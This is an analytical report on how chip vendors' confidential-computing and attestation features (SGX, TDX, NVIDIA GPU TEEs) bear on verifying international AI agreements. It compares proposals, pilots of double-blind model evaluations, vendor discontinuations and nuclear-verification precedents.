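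Microsoft replaced the older machines with the DCsv3 and DCdsv3, which also have SGX. It previewed them in November 2021 and made them generally available the following May (Rakeshginjupalli, *Microsoft Azure DCsv3 and DCdsv3 virtual machines are now generally available*, 2022). Customers therefore had four years to move. The newer machines use third-generation Xeon Scalable chips and have 1,500 times as much protected memory, according to Microsoft's *Public preview* (2021).

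For an AI verifier, however, the move would have weakened the evidence, because the original SGX design in the old Xeon E chips protected against an attacker restoring old memory contents, and the newer chips lack that protection.

Microsoft does not appear to have set a retirement date for the newer SGX machines. When it retires them, it may have no newer SGX machines to offer unless it buys servers with one of the last chips to include the feature. Some of the other replacements Microsoft suggested for DCsv2 already use AMD processors, which cannot run SGX enclaves.

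### AMD and NVIDIA

AMD and NVIDIA also divide their products into tiers. AMD offers encrypted virtual machines on its EPYC server processors but not on its ordinary Ryzen chips for PCs. Within EPYC, it has been less restrictive than Intel. Wccftech's *Intel’s ‘On Demand’ For Xeon CPUs Locks Features Behind Paywall* reported in 2022 that AMD sold the EPYC 9004 series with every feature enabled.

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with the H100, according to Canonical, so its earlier data-centre chips lack it. Its GeForce gaming cards lack it too. This excludes a lot of hardware that can run AI models, including much of what small developers and universities own. A verification scheme would still need a list from each chip company, including Intel, of which individual products on sale in late 2026 have the feature, because these broad divisions are not specific enough.

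### What the feature adds to the bill

No current list prices are available for two machines that differ only in SGX, so the price of the feature alone can't be measured directly. The closest comparison is in Microsoft's *DCsv2-series*, which says that the retired SGX machines cost the same per physical core as Microsoft's ordinary Dv5 and Dsv5 machines. By that measure, SGX cost nothing extra.

Microsoft had turned off hyper-threading on the SGX machines for security, so an SGX machine with eight cores offered eight virtual processors instead of the sixteen on an ordinary eight-core machine. A customer would have paid twice as much per virtual processor on the SGX machine.

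A current calculation for rented machines would be

extra cost = machines × hours × (hourly price with the feature − hourly price without it)

The formula still lacks two hourly prices, one for a DCdsv3 machine and one for an ordinary machine with the same processor generation, cores, memory and region. For a developer that buys its servers, the missing figures are the prices of two Xeon models that differ only in whether they have the feature, or the price of an On Demand key. Even without these figures, the formula shows that each extra cent per hour adds about $88 a year for one machine that runs all the time, and $87,600 for a thousand.

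Suppose the verifier wanted quotes from every server in the earlier training run, which used ten thousand AI chips for 29 days. At eight chips per server, that is 1,250 servers. If the feature added a dollar per hour to each server, the total would be $870,000. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost $13.9 million, so the feature would add about 6%. A large developer could afford that, and would probably have more trouble if nobody would sell it the feature. A university with old gaming cards might have to replace its hardware to comply.

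### Do restricted features spread?

Product tiers have a reasonable defence. Security features are expensive to design and maintain, and if the customers who want them pay more, others can pay less. A vendor that had to put every feature in every chip might develop fewer features. Restricted features often become widely available later. TDX went from four cloud providers to general sale in about a year, Intel extended the full SGX memory limit to more processor models, and Trust Authority became free for many users.

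The evidence that features spread is better than the evidence that tiers pay for them. Intel has not said how much On Demand earned, and the scheme seems to have ended after two generations of chips. ServeTheHome suspected at the time that Intel wanted more money from existing customers ("wallet share") rather than more customers.

People who already owned fourth-generation chips without TDX also gained nothing when it became more widely available. Intel can withdraw even a widely available feature. It put SGX in every third- and fourth-generation Xeon Scalable model that Lenovo's servers use, and has since announced the end of SGX.

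The delay could matter to an AI agreement. If an agreement requiring TDX had taken effect in mid-2023, a developer with its own data centre would have had to wait about six months for the fifth generation and then buy new servers. A bank seeking better security could have tolerated that, but a verifier would have had no TDX quotes from the developer's own servers in the meantime, and a large training run can finish in less than six months.

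## Which AI verification proposals depend on vendors' features?

The proposals for verifying AI agreements that depend most on chip vendors are those designed to protect a developer's secrets. A verifier that has to check a claim without seeing the model usually needs attestation, which chip vendors have to build into their products. Inspectors who are allowed to enter a data centre, question its staff and read its code need very little from those vendors. SGX has only a small part in these proposals, because AI models run mainly on accelerators such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). But a protected GPU still works with a TEE on the server's main processor, and current Intel servers use SGX to sign that TEE's quotes.

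### One layer inside the chip and five outside it

Baker and colleagues published their scheme in July 2025, after a literature review and 18 interviews with experts. The scheme covers rules on computing that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, and it assumes that some governments will try hard to hide violations. The verifier has to confirm that a country's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that the country has no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

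The scheme has six layers. In principle, a complete version of any one of them could verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | What it does | What it needs from chip vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Secure boot and confidential computing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | Links that a device can tap and read |
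| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total use, and trusted machines rerun some of the declared work | Little beyond accurate technical data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Nothing |
| Interviews | Investigators look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Nothing |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | Nothing |

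Only the on-chip layer relies on security features inside the AI chips. Baker and colleagues base it on confidential computing and on secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting software that lacks an approved signature. Vendors control both features, so this layer depends on them. Its open research problems include developing well-vetted, open-source designs for these features and getting the designs into leading AI chips. Researchers can develop the designs themselves, but a vendor has to agree to put them in its chips.

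Vendors can also make the network taps less useful by adding a feature. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, some of its servers can encrypt the traffic between their GPUs as part of confidential computing. A tap on such a link would record only encrypted data. To read it, the verifier would need the keys, which the hardware may not release, or an agreement to turn the encryption off. The two layers are therefore less independent than they seem where they use the same links.

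If every vendor dropped confidential computing, the other five layers would remain, but some of them are still mainly proposals. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around the technical layers, both on and off the chip. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

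### What inspectors can replace

In their catalogue *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart are more hopeful about verification without advanced chips. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that do not exist yet. They consider three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that an evaluation tested the right model.

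A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering challenges from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies after time t must be within

distance = c × t ÷ 2

of the server, where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. The chip has to sign the reply with a private key that its owner cannot extract, because with a stolen key another machine nearer to the server could answer in its place. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years, and notes that NVIDIA's H100 already has a TEE that could do the signing. Scher and Thiergart think the chips would probably need better protection against tampering first. Without the feature, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras. They could begin immediately, but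 only if the country let them in.

For the second goal, Scher and Thiergart find limits on network bandwidth especially promising. Suppose a group of 128 chips has fast links between the chips but a link to the outside that carries only 10 megabytes a second. Answering users' questions at 100,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, with four bytes per token, would use only 0.4 megabytes a second of that link. If the group secretly joined a larger training run for a model with 70 billion parameters, it might have to send 140 gigabytes of updates at a time, and each transfer would take almost four hours.

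This method needs physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but no TEE and no access to anyone's code. Its weakness is that training methods are changing. Ansari reports research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. With that reduction, the same transfer would take a little over two minutes, so the parties would have to keep tightening the limit, which would eventually interfere with ordinary use.

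TEEs are most important for the third goal. An inspector could compare the models directly, but would then have access to the weights the developer wanted to protect. Scher and Thiergart would instead use NVIDIA's confidential computing to run only code that both sides have approved, without letting either side see the other's data. They expected minimal versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

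Most methods in the catalogue are estimated to need years of research and development. Engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG, a purpose-built secure processor that works beside an AI chip, in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. With a few years of work, developers could probably make current AI systems refuse to help violate an agreement, but this may be extremely difficult with more capable systems.

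Scher and Thiergart's case for inspections depends on their assumption that governments badly want an agreement. A government that would accept a signed quote from a foreign data centre, and offer one from its own, might still refuse to admit foreign inspectors, which would leave no ready substitute for the technical feature.

### How ready the hardware is

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. He rates each one as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. Where his sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating.

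Of the six verification mechanisms, only physical inspection is currently deployable. Attesting AI workloads with TEEs requires R&D, and so do FlexHEG devices and cryptographic records that prove how a developer trained a model. Joint control, in which a large training run cannot start until several governments have signed their approval, is speculative. Remote attestation with cryptographic licences is near-term if it builds on existing commercial products, but requires R&D if it has to resist a state that possesses the chips.

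Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Many proposals therefore depend on features that vendors have not made yet and may never choose to make. One example is a secure way to count a chip's operations. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use, which someone could adapt to measure training compute. But its designers meant them for finding faults, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so a dishonest owner might be able to change the count. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

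He also argues that the hardware does not have to be perfectly tamper-proof. A state with a specialised laboratory can open and alter a single chip, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. An agreement could therefore aim for hardware that reveals tampering and combine it with inspections, as nuclear safeguards do. This standard is sensible and makes an imperfect feature more useful, but it does not help when the feature is missing.

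### Two evaluations inside protected machines

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early practical test from 2024. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, ran an evaluation with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit whose PySyft software manages the approvals. They used a protected machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The machine combined an NVIDIA H100 with an AMD processor that had SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. It used neither SGX nor any other Intel feature.

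Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its secret models, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of confidential tests. Each side also made an imitation of its material so that a researcher could write the evaluation program without seeing the original.

Both organisations then read and approved the program. NVIDIA's and Microsoft's attestation services checked signed measurements of the machine's software, from its startup code to the application. The model and the questions travelled to the machine over an encrypted channel. The machine ran the program, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

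The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the program and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. The rest of the time went to preparing the program and agreeing to run it.

The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation and enforce its terms with existing hardware. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot did not test whether they would trust the hardware with real secrets. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The participants also warned that larger clusters might leak information through the timing of messages between GPUs.

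*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced Google's pilot on 27 August. This pilot did involve real secrets. Besides the MLCommons questions, the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on its own private questions about harmful content. Like the British machine, Google's had one H100, but its main processor used Intel's TDX.

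In the two pilots, PySyft worked with processors from two companies but with the same model of NVIDIA GPU. If one processor vendor had dropped its TEE, a verifier could probably have switched to the other, but neither pilot provides an alternative to NVIDIA's GPUs.

Google's pilot also relied heavily on Google, whose own services signed and verified the attestation report, according to Trask and colleagues. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get an identical copy, because each build included private signing keys. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and nobody outside Google could check all of it. The evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, knew about the proprietary code and accepted the set-up. A rival government probably would not, because the company under examination also vouched for the machine.

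Opinions differ on what prevents wider use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), which predates Google's pilot, said such evaluations would have to become significantly more efficient before anyone could use them on frontier models. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. The evidence so far is compatible with both views, because Google's model was small enough to fit on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs, and nobody has yet piloted a double-blind evaluation across several machines.

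### From one GPU to a whole rack

Ansari gives scale as the main limitation of TEEs because his sources describe protection for only one GPU at a time. NVIDIA says a newer mode for eight-GPU H100 and H200 servers protects all eight GPUs and the four switches between them within one virtual machine, but leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. NVIDIA's next generation of eight-GPU servers also encrypts those links. According to NVIDIA, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of equipment that works as one large computer, has a single protected area that spans 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

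The earlier training run on ten thousand chips would need 10,000 protected areas with single GPUs, 1,250 with eight-GPU servers, and 139 with full racks. The verifier would have to attest each one, make sure none was missing, and check that the connections between racks were also protected. Ansari's information on the single-GPU limit was out of date, but he was probably right that TEEs suit small, well-defined tasks better than whole frontier training runs. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next milestone.

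Performance is unlikely to be the main obstacle. NVIDIA ran a large open model, Qwen 3.5, on one of its eight-GPU servers and found that confidential computing reduced output by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the requests and how many arrived at once. The test covered answering requests, not training, which puts different demands on the links between chips.

### Does the processor still matter?

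There is a strong case that SGX itself is a poor precedent for AI verification. An agreement on frontier AI would depend on accelerators, most of which NVIDIA sells, and NVIDIA has better commercial reasons to protect AI models than Intel had to protect small pieces of software. Even Ansari, who discusses Intel's products at some length, considers TDX more relevant than SGX because TDX could isolate a whole training program.

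An evaluation that runs on a GPU also needs the main processor. On an Intel server, the program and the software that controls the GPU run on that processor, inside a trust domain that TDX measures. The GPU signs a separate report about its own hardware and firmware with a private key installed during manufacture. The verifier, or NVIDIA's attestation service, then checks both sets of evidence against the expected values.

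If everything matches, the model's owner releases the decryption key to the trust domain. The trust domain decrypts the model, then encrypts it again to send to the GPU. In the single-GPU mode, it places the encrypted model in a buffer that NVIDIA uses to pass encrypted data between the trust domain and the GPU.

If the server's owner could break into the trust domain, they could read the key in the processor's memory or replace the evaluation program with one that always gives a good score, and the GPU would still produce a genuine report. This is why NVIDIA requires a processor with its own TEE for confidential computing on the H100. For protected containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists only AMD processors with SEV-SNP and Intel processors with TDX. The Intel processors listed are fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 chips, which use an SGX enclave to sign TDX quotes.

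The protection of an NVIDIA GPU in an Intel server therefore still depends partly on SGX, even if the evaluation program never uses SGX directly. Intel's withdrawal of SGX will not necessarily end that protection, because Intel is preparing another way to sign TDX quotes, and a verifier can ask for a server with an AMD processor instead.

The main processor in the Vera Rubin rack is NVIDIA's own Vera, which CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* describes as an Arm-compatible processor with confidential computing. The processor's TEE is still necessary, but Intel and AMD no longer supply it. Their plans could therefore no longer disrupt verification, but buyers also lose the choice between them. One company would provide the GPU, the processor, the links and, if the verifier used NVIDIA's service, the check on all three. Buyers still have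 a choice for now. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported in October that NVIDIA had also extended confidential computing to Rubin systems with x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make.

NVIDIA designed the new Confidential Bare Metal option in the same announcement for AI developers that run models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres and want to manage the software themselves. NVIDIA says that these developers "operate and verify the environment themselves", which keeps the owner of the servers from accessing the model. Under an AI agreement, however, the verifier needs evidence to check the developer, so the option would be useful only if outsiders could also use attestation to check which software the developer chose to run.

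Strong demand from AI developers makes NVIDIA less likely to abandon confidential computing, but it is a much weaker reason to maintain the parts that only a verifier needs. Intel's withdrawal of SGX is a useful precedent for the risk that NVIDIA will drop those parts. It is a more direct precedent for small checks such as the training-log program, which needs only a CPU.

### What would remain without the features

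If vendors left the relevant feature out of all new chips, some proposals would no longer work, some would work less well or expose more secrets, and others would hardly change.

| Proposal | Vendor feature it uses | Does the feature exist? | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fails without the feature** | | | |
| Double-blind evaluation | TEEs on the processor and GPU, with attestation | Yes; both pilots used one GPU | One side reveals its model or its questions |
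| Attested total of training compute | TEE on a processor, and protected logs from AI chips | The processor's part does | Inspection of the logs, or the developer's word |
| Chips that report their location | A private key that the owner cannot extract | Partly; current protection may be too weak | Inspectors and cameras |
| Counting operations on the chip | Counters that the owner cannot change | No; existing counters are for finding faults | Estimates from power use and billing records |
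| **Loses accuracy or privacy** | | | |
| The six-layer scheme | Secure boot and confidential computing on AI chips | Partly | Five layers, with larger margins of error |
| Rerunning samples of training | Firmware that saves records of the model during training | Not in a form ready for treaties | Records that the developer supplies |
| Recognising training from usage data | Usage counters in AI chips | Yes | Power and network data |
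| **Hardly changes** | | | |
| Limits on network bandwidth | None | Not applicable | The limits, while they remain effective |
| Physical inspection | None | Not applicable | The whole method |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | None | Not applicable | The whole method |

The proposals at the top fail as technical methods, but the parties could still pursue some of the same aims in other ways. Long before double-blind evaluation existed, evaluators tested secret models, usually by sending their questions to the developer and trusting it not to misuse them. That may be acceptable for testing a company's product, but not for a government's test of whether a rival's model can help design weapons, because the questions themselves could be dangerous.

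Among the proposals that would lose accuracy, rerunning samples of training shows most clearly what a vendor's feature adds. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, and the verifier picks some of the stretches in between and repeats them on a computer that both sides trust. If one stretch in twenty is false, 50 random checks will find at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

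The checks reveal false records of declared work but not training runs that the developer never declared. Ansari describes a version by Yonadav Shavit in which firmware on the chips saves the records and inspectors examine the logs of randomly chosen chips. An undeclared run would leave traces on the chips that did it. Without such firmware, the verifier has to estimate the chips' total work another way, such as from their power use, and check whether the declared work accounts for all of it.

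The estimate has to be quite accurate. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 7.9% of the 87.6 million that ten thousand chips provide in a year. The verifier can rule out a hidden run of that size only if its margin of error is below 7.9%. A 5% margin would leave 4.4 million chip-hours unaccounted for, which is too few for the run, but a 10% margin would leave 8.8 million, which is enough.

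Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features eventually to give the smallest margins of error of any layer. Losing those features might be tolerable for a developer with ten thousand chips if power meters and other evidence were accurate to within 5%, but with a hundred thousand chips the margin would have to be below 0.8%. Classifiers that recognise training from usage data are far less accurate than that. Ansari reports that they reached 95% accuracy with cooperative users, and that nobody has systematically tested them against users who try to disguise their work.

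## Do vendors' features last as long as agreements need them?

The case for calling this kind of verification fragile has four premises:

1. An AI agreement needs verification for many years.
2. A vendor decides how long a feature lasts.
3. Verifiers provide only a small part of the demand for the feature.
4. Comparable features have ended sooner than agreements do.

If all of these are true, a scheme that depends on a vendor's feature will probably need it for longer than the vendor supplies it. Most of the evidence so far comes from SGX, though, and one feature from one company can't establish a general rule.

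### Lifetimes of features and treaties

No international agreement yet uses technical checks to verify AI training, so nuclear arms-control treaties are the closest guide to how long such an agreement might last.

| | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SGX and its services** | | | |
| SGX in new client chips | 2015 | 2021 | 6 |
| SGX in new generations of mainstream server chips | 2021 | 2027, when the last one is due | 6 |
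| Security updates for SGX servers | 2021 | Early 2030s | 9 to 12 |
| EPID attestation | 2015 at the earliest | April 2025 | Under 10 |
| Paid upgrades to SGX memory | 2023 | 2025, apparently | About 3 |
| **Treaties** | | | |
| SALT I interim agreement, a US–Soviet freeze on missile launchers | 1972 | 1977 | 5 |
| Inspections under the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles | 1988 | 2001 | 13 |
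| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | 1994 | 2009 | 15 |
| New START, a later successor | 2011 | 2026 | 15 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | None set | 56 so far |

Intel included SGX in new chips for about six years on each product line. That is longer than the SALT I interim agreement lasted, but less than half as long as START I or New START. Intel plans to update the first SGX servers for longer, nine to twelve years. That might have been long enough for an agreement with New START's original ten-year term, if the parties had signed it soon after the servers went on sale. A ten-year agreement signed now would run until the end of 2036, several years after the updates stop.

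The SGX rows are a biased sample, since SGX attracts attention because Intel dropped it. Intel has kept its AES encryption instructions in new processors since 2010. It has an obvious reason to keep them, because web browsers and disk encryption use them constantly. AMD has sold server chips that encrypt whole virtual machines since 2017. TDX went on general sale only at the end of 2023, which is too recent to count either way. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that a feature with few users can disappear well within the term of a typical treaty.

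Verification can also stop before a treaty ends. The pandemic halted New START inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. A feature that lasted nine years would have been enough for all the inspections. Governments might choose a short AI agreement, because few would want to fix rules for fifteen years in a field that changes every few months. But if they intend to renew it, they will need a working feature at each renewal.

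### How much notice vendors give

Intel gave its SGX server customers unusually long notice, but several other changes to its plans since the start of 2025 came with much less. In January 2025, it cancelled Falcon Shores, the data-centre GPU it had been counting on for success in AI (Meyer, 2025, *Intel's AI dreams slip further out of reach*).

In November 2025 Intel cancelled the versions of Diamond Rapids with eight memory channels. Diamond Rapids is the last server generation to include SGX. Memory channels are the paths between a processor and its memory, and servers with eight cost less than the planned sixteen-channel ones because they can use a simpler motherboard and fewer memory modules. According to ServeTheHome's *Intel Cancels its Mainstream Next-Gen Xeon Server Processors*, the cancelled versions would have succeeded a popular line of Xeon 6 chips. Server makers heard rumours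 about a month before the news came out, and Intel confirmed the cancellation when ServeTheHome asked. *Intel Cancels its Mainstream Future Xeon* (Kennedy, 2025) dates the report to 16 November. ServeTheHome had expected the new generation in the second half of 2026, so server makers lost a mainstream product roughly a year before they would have sold it.

The cancellation also gives buyers fewer choices if they want a new server with SGX. Intel said it would extend the sixteen-channel platform "down the stack", which suggests cheaper models will follow, but buyers will still need the larger platform.

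The release dates have also moved. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's upcoming Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' server CPUs reportedly delayed to 2027* (2026) described an unofficial leak that put Diamond Rapids in mid-2027 and its successor, Coral Rapids, in mid-2028, starting with eight-channel versions. Later reports also give 2027 for Diamond Rapids. If the rest of the leak is correct, the cheaper eight-channel servers will return with Coral Rapids, the first generation without SGX. Intel has also said it may release Coral Rapids earlier if customers want it, which would shorten the time in which its newest server chips have SGX.

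Routine discontinuations can be even faster. Intel's *Product Change Notification* (2025) announced the end of one Xeon 6 model, the 6979P, on 4 August 2025. Customers had 102 days, until 14 November, to place final orders, and Intel planned the last shipments for the following May. They probably lost little, because Intel directed them to the similar 6978P. But if an agreement had listed approved models, its parties would have had to amend it to allow the replacement.

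These cases show that a vendor can change which chips it releases, and when, faster than governments usually change a treaty, although Intel did not remove a security feature from any chip that went on sale. They leave little doubt that the vendor makes these decisions, but large customers can influence them. A verifier's influence would therefore depend on how large a customer it was.

### A small customer

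The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), probably the best-known verification body, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It reports having more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. An order of that size might matter to a camera maker, but it would be negligible to a company that sells millions of chips. A body that wanted one server in each large data centre to add up training logs would probably buy even fewer devices.

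The main customers for AI chips are far larger. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Customers like these may want confidential computing, but they have little use for features that only a verifier needs, such as a protected operation counter or a location key. The premise about demand is therefore much stronger for those features than for ordinary confidential computing.

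Nuclear inspectors depend on products with a small market. *The U.S./IAEA Workshop on Software Sustainability for Safeguards Instrumentation* (Pepper, Pickett et al., 2015) describes a May 2014 workshop on the software in inspection instruments. Companies had an incentive to maintain their software if there was a market for it. National laboratories could maintain software that made no money, but they needed steady funding to do so.

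Much of the software was also proprietary, and its owners' rights could keep the IAEA from seeing the source code, even to make a small fix. Some products came from developers so small that if one programmer fell ill or died, there might be nobody left who understood the code. Buying from a specialist that cares about verification reduces the risk of neglect, but the specialist may disappear.

### Chips that developers already own

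Even if all four premises are true, removing a feature affects only new chips, and those already in data centres keep it. Developers also replace AI chips within a few years, so any lasting agreement has to adapt to new hardware whether or not a vendor drops a feature. On this view, the parties could address the loss of a feature in a review they would need to hold anyway.

This is a good reply, but its force depends on how quickly the older chips become a small part of the total. Suppose that the world has an amount of AI compute S when a vendor sells the last chip with the feature, and that the total then grows by a factor G each year. After t years the total is S × Gᵗ, while the older chips still supply at most S. Their share is therefore at most

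S ÷ (S × Gᵗ) = G⁻ᵗ

If compute triples every year, the older chips' share after two years is at most 3⁻², or 11%. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives slightly faster growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would make the share at most 9%.

| Growth per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
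|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% | 30% | 13% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| 3.3 times | 30% | 9% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 times | 25% | 6% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The last row roughly describes a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows around fourfold a year.

These shares are upper limits, because they assume that every older chip had the feature and that nobody retires any. The second assumption is fairly realistic over two or three years, at least for OpenAI, which, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts and so keeps chips for several years. The two parts of the reply conflict, because the faster developers replace their chips, the faster the older ones' share falls and the less it helps that those chips still have the feature.

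The calculation also starts when sales of the older chips stop, which may be long after the vendor announces the removal. If the last SGX generation arrives in mid-2027, Intel's customers will have had more than half a year's warning before it even goes on sale. Similar notice for an AI chip would give the parties time to look for a substitute before the share began to fall.

They might need all of it. New START took ten months just to get from signature to entry into force. If an amendment took that long after sales of the older chips stopped, and compute grew by 3.3 times a year, 63% of the world's AI compute would be in newer chips when the amendment took effect. Limiting large training runs to the older chips in the meantime would keep those runs off most of the new capacity, and developers would strongly oppose such a rule.

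The reply is correct for checks that need only a few machines. The training-log program runs on one server, so the share of the world's processors that have SGX does not matter. The parties could set some servers aside and use them until the lack of updates and fresh collateral became unacceptable. But the program would still need credible logs from the AI chips, and new chips without the feature could not supply them.

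The reply fails for checks that every AI chip must support, such as proof of location or a protected count of operations. At the current rate of growth, about 90% of the world's AI compute would lack the feature within two years. If total compute grew to only 1.5 times its size each year, more than 40% would still have the feature after two years, and the parties could adapt at closer to the usual speed of diplomacy.

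### How nuclear inspectors replace their cameras

The IAEA has kept up inspections for decades while its equipment has gone out of date. It approved a digital surveillance system for use in July 1998. *D&IS Programme 2012–2013*, an IAEA plan for developing inspection equipment, described cameras of this type as "aging" and reported that their replacements were in field tests. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015) described the equipment that the IAEA was replacing as obsolete.

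According to *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (Hadfi, 2014), the IAEA had spent more than five years developing the new system with other inspectorates, member states and commercial vendors. It intended to replace more than 1,200 cameras within four or five years, and in 2015 it expected to finish by 2019. The change would thus have taken about ten years from the start of development, and the older type of camera would have been in use for about two decades.

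The IAEA took several precautions that an AI verifier could copy. It had outside experts look for weaknesses in the new camera and had third parties assess the supplier's reliability. It also planned a way to connect older cameras to the new system and sought support from the factory while it installed the equipment.

The software for reviewing the pictures lasted even longer than the cameras. Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues (2021), in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, report that inspectors had used the old program for more than two decades and that it had become harder and harder to maintain. The new program can play recordings from old and new cameras side by side, so inspectors can review a site that has both.

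The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* describes early work on requirements for a system to replace the current one some time after 2028. But the IAEA still depends on suppliers for parts. Reliable batteries for extreme conditions were scarce, and the pandemic disrupted supplies of rechargeable batteries and storage, so the agency tried to hold a larger stock. The security system at its headquarters was more than 15 years old and proprietary, with few options for service contracts. The agency was testing whether it could switch to more open and standard components.

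The IAEA's cameras are good evidence that a verification system can outlive every device in it. But the IAEA helps to design its cameras, chooses when to replace them and can keep an old model until the new one is ready. Attestation is part of the developer's chip, and the verifier has no say in when the developer buys a different one. Taking four years to replace cameras is also tolerable at nuclear plants, which operate for decades, whereas AI compute would increase more than a hundredfold in that time if it kept growing by 3.3 times a year.

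### Measuring warheads with a 1970s processor

Another idea from nuclear verification is to avoid modern chips entirely. Future treaties may require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. The object's radiation would show this but also reveal design secrets. Researchers have therefore tried since the early 1990s to build an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation and displays only "pass" or "fail".

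Warhead inspection poses a problem that closely resembles the one in AI verification. The warhead's owner must be sure that the inspection device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that it contains no hidden switch that produces a false pass. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser of Princeton University said that an owner who built the machine could make one that "always gives you a green light". After thirty years of work, no device had satisfied both sides.

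*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype built from an Apple IIe home computer. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, whereas modern processors have billions. A chip this simple has little room for a hidden program. The 6502's designers are very unlikely to have planted a flaw that could defeat a type of inspection nobody had yet planned.

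The prototype counts gamma rays in twelve bands of energy and compares the counts with a template from a trusted object. If Mᵢ is the count in one band and Tᵢ is the template's count, the difference between the objects is

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ

A band with 1,100 counts where the template has 1,000 adds 10 to the total. The device passes the object if the total is below a limit both sides agreed on. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the genuine object and added a weak caesium source to make a false one. They measured each 150 times, and the results clearly distinguished the two. One measurement took two to three minutes, and the program was about 4,000 bytes.

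This design depends little on a vendor's plans. A company still makes the 6502, and total production may have reached ten billion. More importantly, enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. If the manufacturer stopped, someone else could make a replacement and compare it with the published circuit.

The training-log program might even run on such a processor. A log with one entry per hour for each of ten thousand chips would have about seven million entries after 29 days. If the 6502 needed 5,000 clock cycles per entry, it would finish in under ten hours at its usual speed of one million cycles a second. Checking a digital signature on the log would add to that time. The two sides could inspect every part of the machine, which they cannot do with a modern Xeon.

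But the machine would have no built-in way to prove to a distant verifier what it was running. Inspectors would have to examine and watch it in person, so the machine could not replace remote attestation where a government refuses to admit inspectors. It also could not test an AI model, because the 6502 can directly address only 64 kilobytes of memory and a 140-gigabyte model needs more than two million times as much.

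The nuclear device is not ready for use either. The prototype has measured laboratory sources but no warheads, and it still relies on newer parts, including a radiation detector and a converter that turns the detector's signals into numbers. Kütt and Glaser also deferred the problem of proving that a particular 6502 is genuine. They suggested comparing X-ray images of the chip with the known circuit, or confirming the chip's age.

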